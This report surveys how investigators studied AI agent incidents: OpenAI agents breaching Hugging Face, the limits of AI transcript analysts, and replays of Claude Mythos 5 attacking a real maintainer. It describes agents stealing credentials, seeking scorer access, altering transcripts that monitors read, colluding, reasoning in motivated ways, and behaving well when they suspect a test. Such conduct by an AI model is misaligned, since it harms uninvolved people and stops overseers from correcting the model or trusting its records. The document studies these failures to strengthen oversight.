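The strongest corroboration came before any of the long reports, when the two companies exchanged information. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. Three days later, while investigating an alert on its own systems, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them during its own response. Willison (2026) calls this a favourite detail of the affair in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

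The credentials alone could have been a coincidence, because two attackers might have stolen the same ones. But Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the outside storage account that OpenAI's agents had used. Each company found these traces before either knew the cases were connected, which makes the link very hard to dispute.

The reports also agree closely on when things happened. Wijk and colleagues report that an agent found working Hugging Face credentials at around 09:40 UTC on 10 July, and OpenAI gives the time as 09:41. They report that the agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers at about 16:00 on 11 July, and OpenAI gives 16:07. This agreement is some evidence that the reconstructed timeline is right, but the two accounts are not fully independent. Wijk and colleagues took some technical details from timelines that the companies had already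 published, and OpenAI's report drew partly on their investigation.

Hugging Face's daily totals are a more independent check, because the company did not need OpenAI's transcripts to see when activity peaked. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the company reconstructed about 17,600 actions, of which 7,677 took place on 11 July, far more than on any other day. Traffic on the message board peaked on the same day. The match is only rough, because the two records count different things.

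OpenAI and the outside investigators disagree on some points. A minor one is that OpenAI says the agent found 14 valid credentials, while the investigators mention two. A more interesting one is the motive for the attack. OpenAI describes it as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the tasks. The investigators had analysis agents label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The analysis agents labelled 97 as wanting access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 as wanting solutions or records of other agents' attempts. When they had to pick one main motive for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%.

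The investigators did not check these labels carefully, and the two motives overlap, since another agent's record might contain a solution and also show how the scorer treated it. I still expect their account to be closer to the truth than OpenAI's because, as they told Forlini, the agents already knew how to produce the answer to any task by the time of the attack.

The accounts also appear to conflict over tampering. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors receive, but the outside investigators found alterations in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both could be right if those transcripts came from a different log, or OpenAI may not have recognised some of the alterations. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it was published, so they could not address the difference in their own. The difference matters because a monitor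 that receives altered entries may miss what an agent did. Someone with access could settle the question fairly quickly by comparing one of the 96 altered transcripts with the log the monitor would have received.

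## Using AI to analyse the records of other AIs

Wijk and two colleagues, who wrote the outside account of the Hugging Face incident, relied on AI for most of the reading. They used agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to search, classify and summarise about 1,300 transcripts. They list their dependence on these agents among the main limitations of their work.

### How long people would need

Many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens. A token averages about three-quarters of an English word, so a transcript of five million tokens has about 3.75 million words and takes 250 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading 1,300 transcripts of that length would take 325,000 hours, or about 160 person-years of full-time work. The three investigators, who had six days on site, would have needed more than 50 years.

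In practice, a person would skim and search for keywords, but that works only if they know what to look for. The investigators did not learn until their last visit that agents had succeeded in altering some of the records.

By then, OpenAI was letting the investigators process up to 400 million tokens a minute, ten times the original limit. At that rate, analysis agents could get through the 1,300 transcripts in this example in about 16 minutes. The investigators estimate that they used about $400,000 of API credits, which OpenAI provided free. That is roughly $300 per transcript, and the agents went through each one many times.

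### From a question to an excerpt

Much of the work consisted of what Wijk and colleagues call classifier sweeps. They chose a kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or helping other agents for no clear benefit, and had GPT-5.6 Sol look for it in every transcript. Because the model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, it worked through the transcripts in sections. For each section, it listed the most relevant entries, explained what was happening in them and rated their importance from 1 to 5.

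An analysis agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the others. It went back to some of the transcripts for context and wrote up its conclusions with the most noteworthy examples. Analysis agents often divided the work among large trees of subagents. The investigators read the write-ups and inspected excerpts, most of which the analysis agents had chosen.

They ran twelve of these sweeps over the full set. One looked for agents that considered warning a human about the hacking. It returned ten hits, of which three to six were real, and none of those agents warned anybody. A person can easily check ten hits, but it is much harder to check whether the sweep missed other cases. The conclusion that agents almost never thought of telling a human depends on how many it missed.

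An important passage can be missed at any stage of this process. As a hypothetical example, suppose the classifier lists 80% of the important passages, the analysis agent includes 80% of those in its write-up, and the investigators notice 80% of those. Only about half of the important passages (0.8³, or 51%) would then influence the investigators' conclusions.

The last stage was a problem in this case because the analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and frequently did not highlight the most important findings. For three of the twelve sweeps, the investigators did not have time to read and use much of the final analysis.

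### What the analysis agents got wrong

Some of the mistakes were ordinary. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data while preparing an early draft of a figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported several made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators also asked for an open-ended search, which produced many claims that did not hold up but did find real conflicts between agents.

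The investigators worked around some of the weaknesses they knew about. Their classifier was very unreliable at distinguishing messages about altering transcripts from messages about tricking the scorer directly, so they merged the two categories in their results. Better prompts also helped somewhat, but they expect the analysis contains other errors they have not caught. They think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors they did catch.

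An agent's claim that it has finished a job properly is poor evidence that it has. *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026) compared the success rates agents reported with the rates people found when they checked, and the gap was large for every agent. By the human checks, the best type of agent succeeded in 79% of cases on average, and the worst in 10%.

GPT-5.6 Sol also often took on the point of view of the agent it was reading about, which was more troubling for an investigation. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a description that made it look harmless. The analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators then had a second analysis agent review the case, and it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too concerning,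 because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

This kind of failure probably affects questions about motive more than questions of fact. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026), a study of the instruction files that programmers write for coding agents, used AI to label large amounts of material. The labelling worked best where the researchers could check the evidence, such as whether one file used another, and worst where the AI had to judge intent. Incident investigators can often use other evidence to establish what an agent did, so they would most like the transcripts to help them judge its intent.

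### Error, bias and deception

The misleading summary of the malicious change might have come from a mistake, a bias or an intent to deceive. The distinction matters because a check that works against one may not work against another.

A slip is a mistake that the model would not make every time. If an analysis agent overlooks a given passage on one reading in ten, it will overlook that passage on two readings in a row only about 1% of the time.

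A biased model repeats the same mistake, so having it read the records again adds little. Different models can also share a bias, since their developers train them on much of the same text. Wijk and colleagues suspect that biases in the AI agents they used for analysis influenced their own impressions. The anecdotes in their report may interpret the attacking agents' reasoning too charitably, or make those agents seem more impressive and better coordinated than they were.

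A deceptive AI analyst reports something it has reason to think is false, or leaves out something it knows is important. It could choose to mislead on exactly the points that matter most, whereas slips are scattered through the results and biases appear wherever the model tends to misjudge.

The investigators had particular reason to worry about deception by their analysis agents because copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had themselves taken part in the incident, cooperating extensively with other agents in activity they knew was unwanted. Reading many pages of such cooperation might also have made an analysis agent more likely to cooperate with the agents it was reading about. Wijk and colleagues noticed no specific lies, but they are not confident that they would have noticed them, and they say their method was not robust to deception.

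The main weakness was that people mostly saw what the analysis agents chose to show them. An analysis agent could have concealed another agent's plan to deceive people just by leaving out a passage, whereas faking the 96 altered transcripts would have required inventing evidence that the investigators could look up. Dishonesty could therefore most easily have distorted one of the reassuring findings, that agents only rarely reasoned about avoiding detection by humans. Wijk and colleagues include this warning with the finding.

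They also point out that nobody could have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI. The reading-time example supports this, since three people could not have read the transcripts even in a year on site. But with more time they could have checked more of the agents' work, and OpenAI, which had originally planned for two days, largely determined how much time they had. They say they are less confident in their understanding of this incident than of simpler ones that people can investigate by hand.

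### Tools for reading transcripts

Several organisations have built tools for analysing the records of AI agents, mostly to find out why an agent passed or failed a test. The UK AI Security Institute worked with the evaluation nonprofit Meridian Labs on one called Inspect Scout. Its users write scanners, which are either prompts that tell a model what to look for or simple programs that search for set phrases. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*, the tool can also split up long transcripts and compare a scanner's results with examples that people have labelled.

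*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) explains how to analyse logs, using an example from hacking challenges in which agents had scored unexpectedly low. The researchers read some transcripts and found that agents were refusing parts of the task. They searched for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" but found only a few cases, because models refuse in many different ways. They then had a model classify the transcripts by the kind of refusal. This model sometimes carried on with the hacking challenge instead of classifying the transcript, until the researchers made its job clearer in the prompt.

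Docent, a tool from the research lab Transluce, lets people search a collection of transcripts by describing the behaviour they want to find. Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (June 2026) presents a way to make transcript analysis easier to verify. The method separates database queries, which give the same answer every time, from "reading steps", in which a model interprets the results. A reviewer can then see which parts of a conclusion depend on a model's judgement.

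Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, generates new transcripts instead of searching old ones. An auditor model puts the model being tested through simulated situations, and a judge model scores the tested model's behaviour. Anthropic first tried Petri on 14 models with 111 written scenarios, and the judges picked out the most concerning transcripts for people to read. After an incident, an investigator could use a tool like this to see whether a model misbehaves in similar situations, but the new transcripts can't establish what happened in the original incident.

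Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) expanded the set to 181 scenarios. Two auditor models ran each scenario, and three judge models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, each scored the resulting 362 transcripts, giving 1,086 scores for every model tested. Anthropic published these results with margins of error but did not compare them with human judgements. The margins reflect variation in scores between transcripts, so they don't account for errors shared by all three judges.

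In May 2026, Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs so that people would see the results as neutral. This removes one conflict of interest, but the tool's users must still choose a judge model, and most of the strongest ones come from the companies whose models are being tested.

### How accurate the tools are

Published figures on the accuracy of these tools are harder to find than descriptions of them. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) report that scores from *Bloom*, an Anthropic tool that measures how often a model shows a chosen behaviour, correlate strongly with labels they assigned by hand. An AI judge that is consistently too lenient could still produce a strong correlation, because it can rank the transcripts correctly.

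The research organisation RAND compared AI graders with people without expertise in the subject. In several cases the AI graders were at least as accurate and took less than a thousandth of the time and money. A single detailed set of grading instructions worked better than more elaborate methods. These results are encouraging for routine grading, but deciding whether an agent meant to deceive someone is closer to expert work.

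Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, measured how consistent a model's labels were. Transect is an AI Security Institute package, built on Inspect Scout, that lays out a long run on a timeline. They tried it on a run in which an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 generated almost 13 million tokens while producing a machine-learning paper. Claude Opus 4.7 also labelled 580 of the agent's outputs by type of research activity, five times each, and gave the same label all five times for 82% of them.

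The researchers warn that this shows only that the labels are stable, since a model that misapplies a category can make the same mistake five times. The model labelled only two of the 580 outputs as forming a hypothesis. The agent may have formed few hypotheses of its own, or the model may have left some unlabelled because they came up during other work and it had to choose one main activity for each output. Pilditch and colleagues therefore treat a missing label as weak evidence that the behaviour was absent.

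Analysts make many choices, such as which model to use and how to define a category, that can change the result even when each seems reasonable. In the Hugging Face investigation, for example, the estimated share of agents interested in tampering depended heavily on how strict the criteria were. Writing down the criteria before seeing any results makes it harder to choose, even by accident, the ones that give the most striking answer.

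### Checking an AI analyst

The easiest check is to require the AI analyst to quote the record. Dubois and colleagues report that scanners sometimes flag content that is clearly not in a transcript, and that requiring them to cite the relevant lines reduces this. An ordinary program can then confirm that each quotation appears at the cited place. This would catch many invented findings but can't reveal what the analyst left out, and the misleading summary of the malicious change could have quoted the record accurately throughout.

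Having another analyst repeat the work can reveal omissions. When OpenAI repeated part of the investigators' search for the writers of messages about the attack, it found some writers their agents had missed. The second analyst should not see the first one's conclusions. The agent that reviewed the summary of the malicious change was commenting on an existing account, so its response is weak evidence of what it would have concluded from the transcript alone.

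Using a model from another developer for the repeat is better still. It is less likely to share the first model's biases or to favour the agents under investigation, so its agreement is stronger evidence than agreement from a second copy of the first model. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) had 16 models rate the severity of failures in coding transcripts and found that they had different systematic biases, some judging more harshly than others.

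How an investigator combines different models' answers also affects which cases are found. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searches for cheating with three models, each of which gives a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) reports cases where the average confidence is at least 5. If one model gives a 9 and the others each give a 2, the average is 4.3 and the case goes unreported. This rule limits false alarms when counting cheats across thousands of tests. In an incident investigation, however, one overlooked case could be the most important, so a person should review any case on which the models disagree that sharply.

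Using another developer's model poses practical problems. OpenAI would have to let a competitor's system process its models' raw reasoning, which it protected closely enough to allow only thirty verbatim excerpts in the public report. The other developer might also have to switch off some of its safety filters. OpenAI's own filters for hacking content caused problems for the investigators at first, and being able to turn them off was crucial to the work. Running a model with downloadable weights on OpenAI's servers would avoid sending the data to a competitor, but that model might analyse the records less well.

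Investigators can also measure how much an AI analyst misses by planting cases for it to find. Apollo Research built its test set of 2,904 transcripts by having a model insert failures, such as exposed passwords or unwanted deletions, into real coding sessions. A filter then removed the implausible ones. Because the researchers knew what each transcript contained, they could score every answer. Investigators of an incident could copy the real transcripts, add a passage in which an agent plans to mislead staff, and check whether the final write-up mentions it.

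This would have been valuable in the Hugging Face investigation, where nobody knew how many cases the sweeps had missed. But Apollo's judges knew which type of failure to look for, which made their task easier than an open-ended investigation. Planted cases are also weaker evidence about an analyst's honesty than about its skill, because a deceptive analyst that recognised a test could report the planted case and omit the real ones.

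People still have to check some of the work. Dubois and colleagues recommend that they do so without knowing the scanner's answer, and that they review both flagged and unflagged transcripts. Human checkers can also disagree. In *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025), a finance study, two students checked the same 198 AI outputs, and one judged 79% of them completely correct while the other judged 92% completely correct. They could see the AI's answers while checking, which may have made them more inclined to agree with it.

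Random checks are good at finding common mistakes. If 10% of an analyst's 1,300 summaries contain an error, a person who checks 50 at random will almost certainly find at least one. But if a dishonest analyst has falsified only five summaries, a random 50 has only about an 18% chance of including any of them. To have a 90% chance of finding one, the person would have to check around 480.

Those figures hold only if the checker would recognise a false summary. Spotting an omission could mean reading the whole transcript, and at 250 hours each, 50 transcripts would take about six person-years. Investigators can instead read random sections and check whether the analysis agents caught what was in them, but ten hours of reading covers only about 4% of one five-million-token transcript. Because human time is so limited, most of it should probably go to checking claims that something did not happen.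 A missing passage would change those conclusions, and a list of accurate quotations cannot show that nothing was missed.

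## Finding out why a model misbehaved

A transcript shows only what a model did once, however carefully people and AI analysts read it. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 sent malicious code to a real software project during a security test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Investigators still have to find out whether the model often behaves like this, whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances, and what in its training or situation caused the behaviour. The answers affect what the developer should do. If a confusing instruction was the cause, rewriting the test may be enough, but a model that attacks outsiders whenever it gets stuck needs different training.

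### METR's proposal

In late July 2026, soon after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. A propensity is what a model tends to do in a given kind of situation, as distinct from what it can do. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading these investigations or at least reviewing them closely.

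Some of METR's questions are about the behaviour itself, such as which models and safeguards were involved and how the agent's reasoning changed during the incident. METR would also ask whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have been willing to go further. Investigators would also look at causes, asking whether particular reinforcement learning runs had strengthened the behaviour, whether it had emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fix would reliably address the cause.

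These questions require different kinds of access, roughly as follows:

| Question | Access that would help to answer it |
|---|---|
| What did the agents do, and did they deceive people or collude? | Complete transcripts and interviews with staff |
| Does the model do this in similar situations, and would it go further? | Permission to run every model involved |
| How often did it do this during training? | Permission to search the training data with an AI classifier |
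| Did a particular part of the training cause it? | Retraining with that part removed |

METR suggests retraining only for especially thorough investigations. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months and proposes narrower early investigations to give the public the basic facts sooner.

### How a replay works

A replay experiment restarts a model from a saved point in the original run. Models choose each word partly at random, so the same starting point can lead to different actions. Investigators replay the unchanged scenario many times to see how often the model misbehaves. They then change one feature, such as a sentence about who owns the target, and repeat the replays. If nothing else differs, a large gap between the two rates is good evidence that the feature affects the behaviour.

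A few replays give only a rough estimate of a change's effect. If a model attacks in 20 of 25 unchanged replays and 10 of 25 changed ones, the rate has fallen by 40 percentage points, but the true effect could plausibly be from about 15 to 65 points.

Replaying an incident can change how investigators interpret it, even if they don't edit the transcript. In its September assessment of earlier incidents involving Claude models, Anthropic described an internal research model that broke into outside systems, realised they were real and immediately stopped. The transcript alone is fairly reassuring, but when Anthropic reran the model from points in it, the model usually continued the attack. The company concluded that the original stop might have been luck.

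Investigators also have to choose where to start a replay. If it starts when the model is about to attack, it can show what would stop the attack, but not what would have kept the model from planning it.

### Replaying the July incident

AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times on simulated computer networks, asking them to retrieve a protected piece of data. It deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI found 19 actions outside the permitted scope in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

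In the most serious run, Mythos 5 failed to solve its challenge by permitted means. It then submitted malicious code to a project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test, and created fake accounts to press for approval. The maintainer never accepted the code, and AISI found no real-world harm.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then replayed this run. When the text from an agent's long task becomes too much for the model to take in, the software replaces the older part with a summary. The researchers took the summary from the moment when Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They added up to 16 pieces of information stating or implying that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the model was on the real internet, then let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another AI system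 simulated realistic responses to the model's commands, so the commands had no effect outside the experiment.

The researchers also questioned the model directly, separately from the task. After about four edits, on average, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But it continued the attack in every replay they observed, even with all 16 edits in place.

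They then added a section to the summary instructing the model not to attack. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. This is worrying, but the fall from every replay to 12% suggests that an explicit prohibition influenced the model far more than facts about who would get hurt. With only 25 replays, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%. It might also be lower if the prohibition were in the original instructions, where a developer would normally put it, because the edited summary contradicted itself.

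Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in conditions where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and behaviour in just three models, all from Anthropic.

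### Anthropic's analysis of the same incident

Anthropic published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on 23 October, the same day as AISI. It reported that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026), Anthropic also replayed the attack from its middle and later stages, and the model stopped on its own in 2% of replays. In a separate test with added evidence that the developers were real people, it stopped in 5%.

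The two organisations therefore agree that facts about the victims did little to stop an attack already under way. XenoSpectrum adds that recognising the harm early did reduce attacks, which fits the point about where a replay starts. The two groups' findings aren't fully independent, because they shared and discussed them as they worked. AISI is also giving METR the transcripts and access so that METR can do its own review.

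Anthropic's result from an earlier incident is harder to reconcile with AISI's. In that incident, Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository while repeatedly stating that it was in a simulation. Anthropic found that moderately clearer evidence that the situation was real made little difference to the model's behaviour, but the model stopped when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic may have used stronger evidence than AISI's 16 edits, or Mythos 5 may have been more committed to its plan in the AISI case. Replaying both incidents with the same added evidence would help show which explanation is right.

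### Testing for a wider pattern

Replaying a single incident can't show how a model behaves in different situations. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore had an AI system generate 100 simulated security challenges, each with a permitted target and a summary of earlier failed attempts. They measured how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge, and examined the reasons the models gave for not trying.

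| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
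| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The incident was clearly not a fluke, at least for Mythos 5. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5's score is less reassuring because it held back mostly when it saw practical obstacles. A more capable model with the same inclinations might have gone ahead.

The rates depend heavily on the scenarios. In Anthropic's own simulated challenge with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30% of the time. AISI's rates for the two newer models were 1% or less. Mythos 5 did worst in both tests, but someone who saw only Anthropic's results would think the newer models much less safe than someone who saw only AISI's.

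Impossible tasks may help cause the behaviour. Some of AISI's original challenges contained a mistake that prohibited the intended solution, and in seven of ten runs with those instructions, Mythos 5 tried to attack the prohibited route anyway. Many of the agents in the Hugging Face incident also had tasks that were probably impossible. Evaluators could test this explanation by replaying the runs with a solvable challenge and everything else unchanged.

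### Written reasoning as evidence of a cause

During the attack, Mythos 5 wrote that the people it was targeting were simulated. This suggests that it made an honest mistake and would have stopped if it had known they were real. Anthropic explained its own incidents similarly in July, saying that they were closer to operational failures. It withdrew that account in September and said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

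The replays are the best reason to doubt the explanation. Evidence against the belief that the maintainer was simulated changed the model's answers but not its behaviour. If that belief had caused the attack, the evidence should have reduced the attacks. However, the researchers asked their questions outside the task, so a model that answered correctly may still have reasoned differently during it. Tech Times UK reports that AISI cautioned that the evidence doesn't establish whether the reasoning caused the attack or only justified a plan the model was already following.

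Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 probably engaged in motivated reasoning, meaning that it reached whatever conclusion let it finish its task. They listed 15 kinds of argument they considered clearly invalid and found more of them in Mythos 5's answers than in any other model's. For example, Mythos 5 took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. Every invalid argument supported the view that the maintainer was simulated.

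That one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it looks. The maintainer was real, so there were few good arguments for "simulated" and plenty for "real". The comparison between models is more informative. Mythos 5 made more invalid arguments than less capable Anthropic models did when they answered the same question.

In a more direct test on its earlier incident, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the original run without the preceding context. These copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system than Mythos 5 had been during the incident. Since the model could interpret the evidence correctly, something about being far into the task seems to have distorted its judgement.

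Answers to direct questions can also be unreliable. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see the answer. Anthropic also found weak evidence in the model's activations that some of its statements were more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it.

Written reasoning is still very useful. AISI's researchers say they could not have understood the incident without it, and it gives investigators explanations to test. But in AISI's replays, only 11% to 57% of the runs in which a model attacked included any written reasoning about harm to real people or systems, depending on the model. When a model does justify its actions, an investigator should treat the justification as unproven and look for evidence that would be different if it were false.

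### Why newer models misbehaved less

The table of simulated challenges shows an improvement among Anthropic's models, from 60% for Mythos 5 to 1% or less for its successors. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed. AISI says it cannot confidently credit the training, because the newer models were also much more likely to recognise that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in such a test in only 2% of its runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time, much less often than the newer models did.

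The low rates could therefore mean that the newer models are less willing to attack outsiders, or that they are as willing as older models but behave well when they suspect someone is checking. Only in the first case would the improvement carry over to real work. UK AISI gave a similar warning about Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. Neither model spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research in UK AISI's tests, but the institute could not rule out that awareness of being tested had affected their behavior.

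Suppose Opus 5 never attacks when it suspects a test and otherwise attacks as often as Mythos 5 does, in 60% of runs. It would have to suspect a test in about 98% of runs to reach an overall rate of 1%. If it mentioned this suspicion in its written reasoning much less often than that, stated suspicion could not explain the whole improvement, but unstated suspicion, of the kind Anthropic detected in Mythos Preview, still might.

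The simplest check is to compare runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't. This can mislead, because the most artificial scenarios may also be the ones where the harm is most obvious, and a model might hold back for either reason. It is better to directly change whether the model suspects a test, as Apollo Research did by editing the reasoning of OpenAI's o3. If an investigator suppressed this suspicion in Opus 5 and its attack rate stayed near 1%, that would be good evidence that training explains the low rate. A sharp rise would suggest that the suspicion had kept the rate low, unless the intervention had damaged the model's judgement in other ways.

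More realistic tests would help too, and AISI is working on them. Real use would be the most convincing comparison, but models seldom face a situation like this one in real use, so a long period without attacks might provide little evidence.

A different kind of awareness can make a model look worse than it is. A model that correctly thinks its targets are simulated may attack because it expects no harm. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its command results were fabricated, which makes its 32% attack rate hard to interpret. Even so, the attacks were outside its assigned task. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already reported a higher attack rate for it than for earlier OpenAI models.

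Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. This seems right, because Mythos 5 said it was in a simulation while it was attacking a real person.

### Looking for a cause in training

Replays can show which features of a situation affect the model's behaviour, but not why they do. AISI suspects that training favoured completing the task over staying within the task's limits. Its evidence is indirect because it had no detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model.

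Anthropic did have that information and still found no single root cause. It looked for biased reasoning in its production models and training data back to the Claude 4 series. Some reinforcement learning transcripts contained such reasoning, but it did not become more common as training went on. Anthropic took this as a sign that its training tasks were not directly rewarding the bias. The bias could still have come from an earlier stage of training, or from a general habit of persistence that led to bias only in unfamiliar situations.

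The company also found that adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. This is better evidence than the decline from one model to the next, because successive models differ in many ways. But it does not show what caused the biased reasoning, and the exercises might also have taught the model to recognise tests.

The retraining that METR proposes would test for the cause more directly. Researchers would train two copies of a model in the same way, except that one would skip a suspect set of tasks, and then put both through the same replays. If the copy trained without those tasks attacked much less often, the tasks probably contributed. Repeating a frontier model's full training would be extremely expensive, so researchers would probably repeat only a late stage or use a smaller model. They might then miss a cause that lies earlier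 in training or appears only at full scale.

### When investigators cannot rerun the model

All of this requires access to the model. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face incident were copies of a research model that METR and Redwood Research could not run. They could count how many agents joined the attack but could not test whether the agents would still have joined if their tasks had been solvable, or if they had known that no automated scorer was reading their transcripts. They also could not test whether the agents would have gone further with a more valuable target.

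Having hundreds of agents in one incident only partly makes up for this. The agents read one another's messages, so one agent's decision could influence many others, and they can't be treated as hundreds of independent replays. They also all worked in the same basic setting, and nobody could change one feature of it to see what happened.

Other models are imperfect substitutes for the research model. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the attack, is publicly available, but it did not have the research model's unusual training in persistence. Anthropic tested Claude models in a scenario inspired by parts of the attack, but the results are evidence about Claude and help very little in explaining why OpenAI's model behaved as it did.

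There is still a reasonable case for restricting access to such a model. It had attacked real companies, and it was trained to keep going when it met obstacles. Reproducing its behaviour might mean running it again without some of its safeguards, and each additional person or system with access would add to the risk.

AISI's method would avoid much of this danger because it never carries out the model's commands. OpenAI could keep the research model on isolated servers and run the replays itself, while outside investigators chose what to change and read the unedited results. But a highly capable model might recognise that the responses to its commands were invented, as GPT-6 Astra usually did. The replays would then be poor evidence of what it would do on a real network.

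## Security and safety risks that outside testers bring

OpenAI had good reason to be careful about who could use a model that had attacked real companies, and developers have similar worries about more ordinary evaluations. An outside evaluator might leak trade secrets or a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that someone with enough computing power could use to run a copy. A thief might steal the evaluator's login. Evaluators who have tested a company's monitoring also know its weaknesses, and that knowledge would help an attacker. A test can also go wrong and harm uninvolved people, as happened several times in 2026.

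Models can leak through outsiders. In February 2023, Meta gave approved researchers copies of LLaMA, and the complete model, including its weights, ended up on a public file-sharing network. In April 2026, Anthropic was investigating a report that an unauthorised group had reached its restricted model Mythos Preview through a vendor's systems, according to eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026). The vendor was not an evaluator, but intruders could also get in through an evaluator's systems.

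### RUSI's access–risk matrix

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) matches each kind of access to the risks it creates. It was written for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, and draws on 39 experts and three workshops held from October to December 2025. Google, which has to decide how much access to give outsiders, supported the project.

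The paper describes seven risks:

- **Model theft:** someone gets a working copy of the model, either by copying its weights or by training an imitation on its answers.
- **Capability reconstruction:** someone learns enough about how the developer trained the model to build a similar one.
- **Model manipulation:** someone alters the model itself, for example by planting a backdoor.
- **Jailbreak:** someone gets past the safety controls without changing the model.
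- **Accidental exposure:** someone reveals sensitive material by mistake.
- **Credential compromise:** an attacker gets hold of an evaluator's login.
- **Access persistence:** an evaluator's access stays open after the work ends, and an attacker exploits it.

The matrix also has a column for weaponisation, the use of a model to cause real harm. Weaponisation can result from the other risks. A "high" rating means an attack would be much harder without this kind of access. "Medium" means the access helps an attacker but isn't the main route, and "low" means it contributes only a little or indirectly.

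| Access to | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Jailbreak | Weaponisation | Exposure | Credentials | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answers | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Internals (read) | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Internals (write) | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Configuration | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
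| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Connected tools | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

The paper calls these ratings indicative. They describe how much the access would help an attacker, not how likely or damaging an attack would be, so adding up a row doesn't give its total risk. The paper concludes that access to answers and to evaluation data carries the lowest overall risk, but in its matrix, configuration has fewer ratings than either and none of them is high.

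An evaluator who wants to check a model's activations for signs of test awareness that don't appear in its written output needs read access to the internals. For this access, the matrix rates theft and accidental exposure as high, and reconstruction, jailbreaks, weaponisation and stolen credentials as medium. Manipulation is blank because the evaluator can't change anything. Persistence is also blank, which is odd because a forgotten login to a model's weights would be dangerous, and the paper says elsewhere that lingering access amplifies every other threat.

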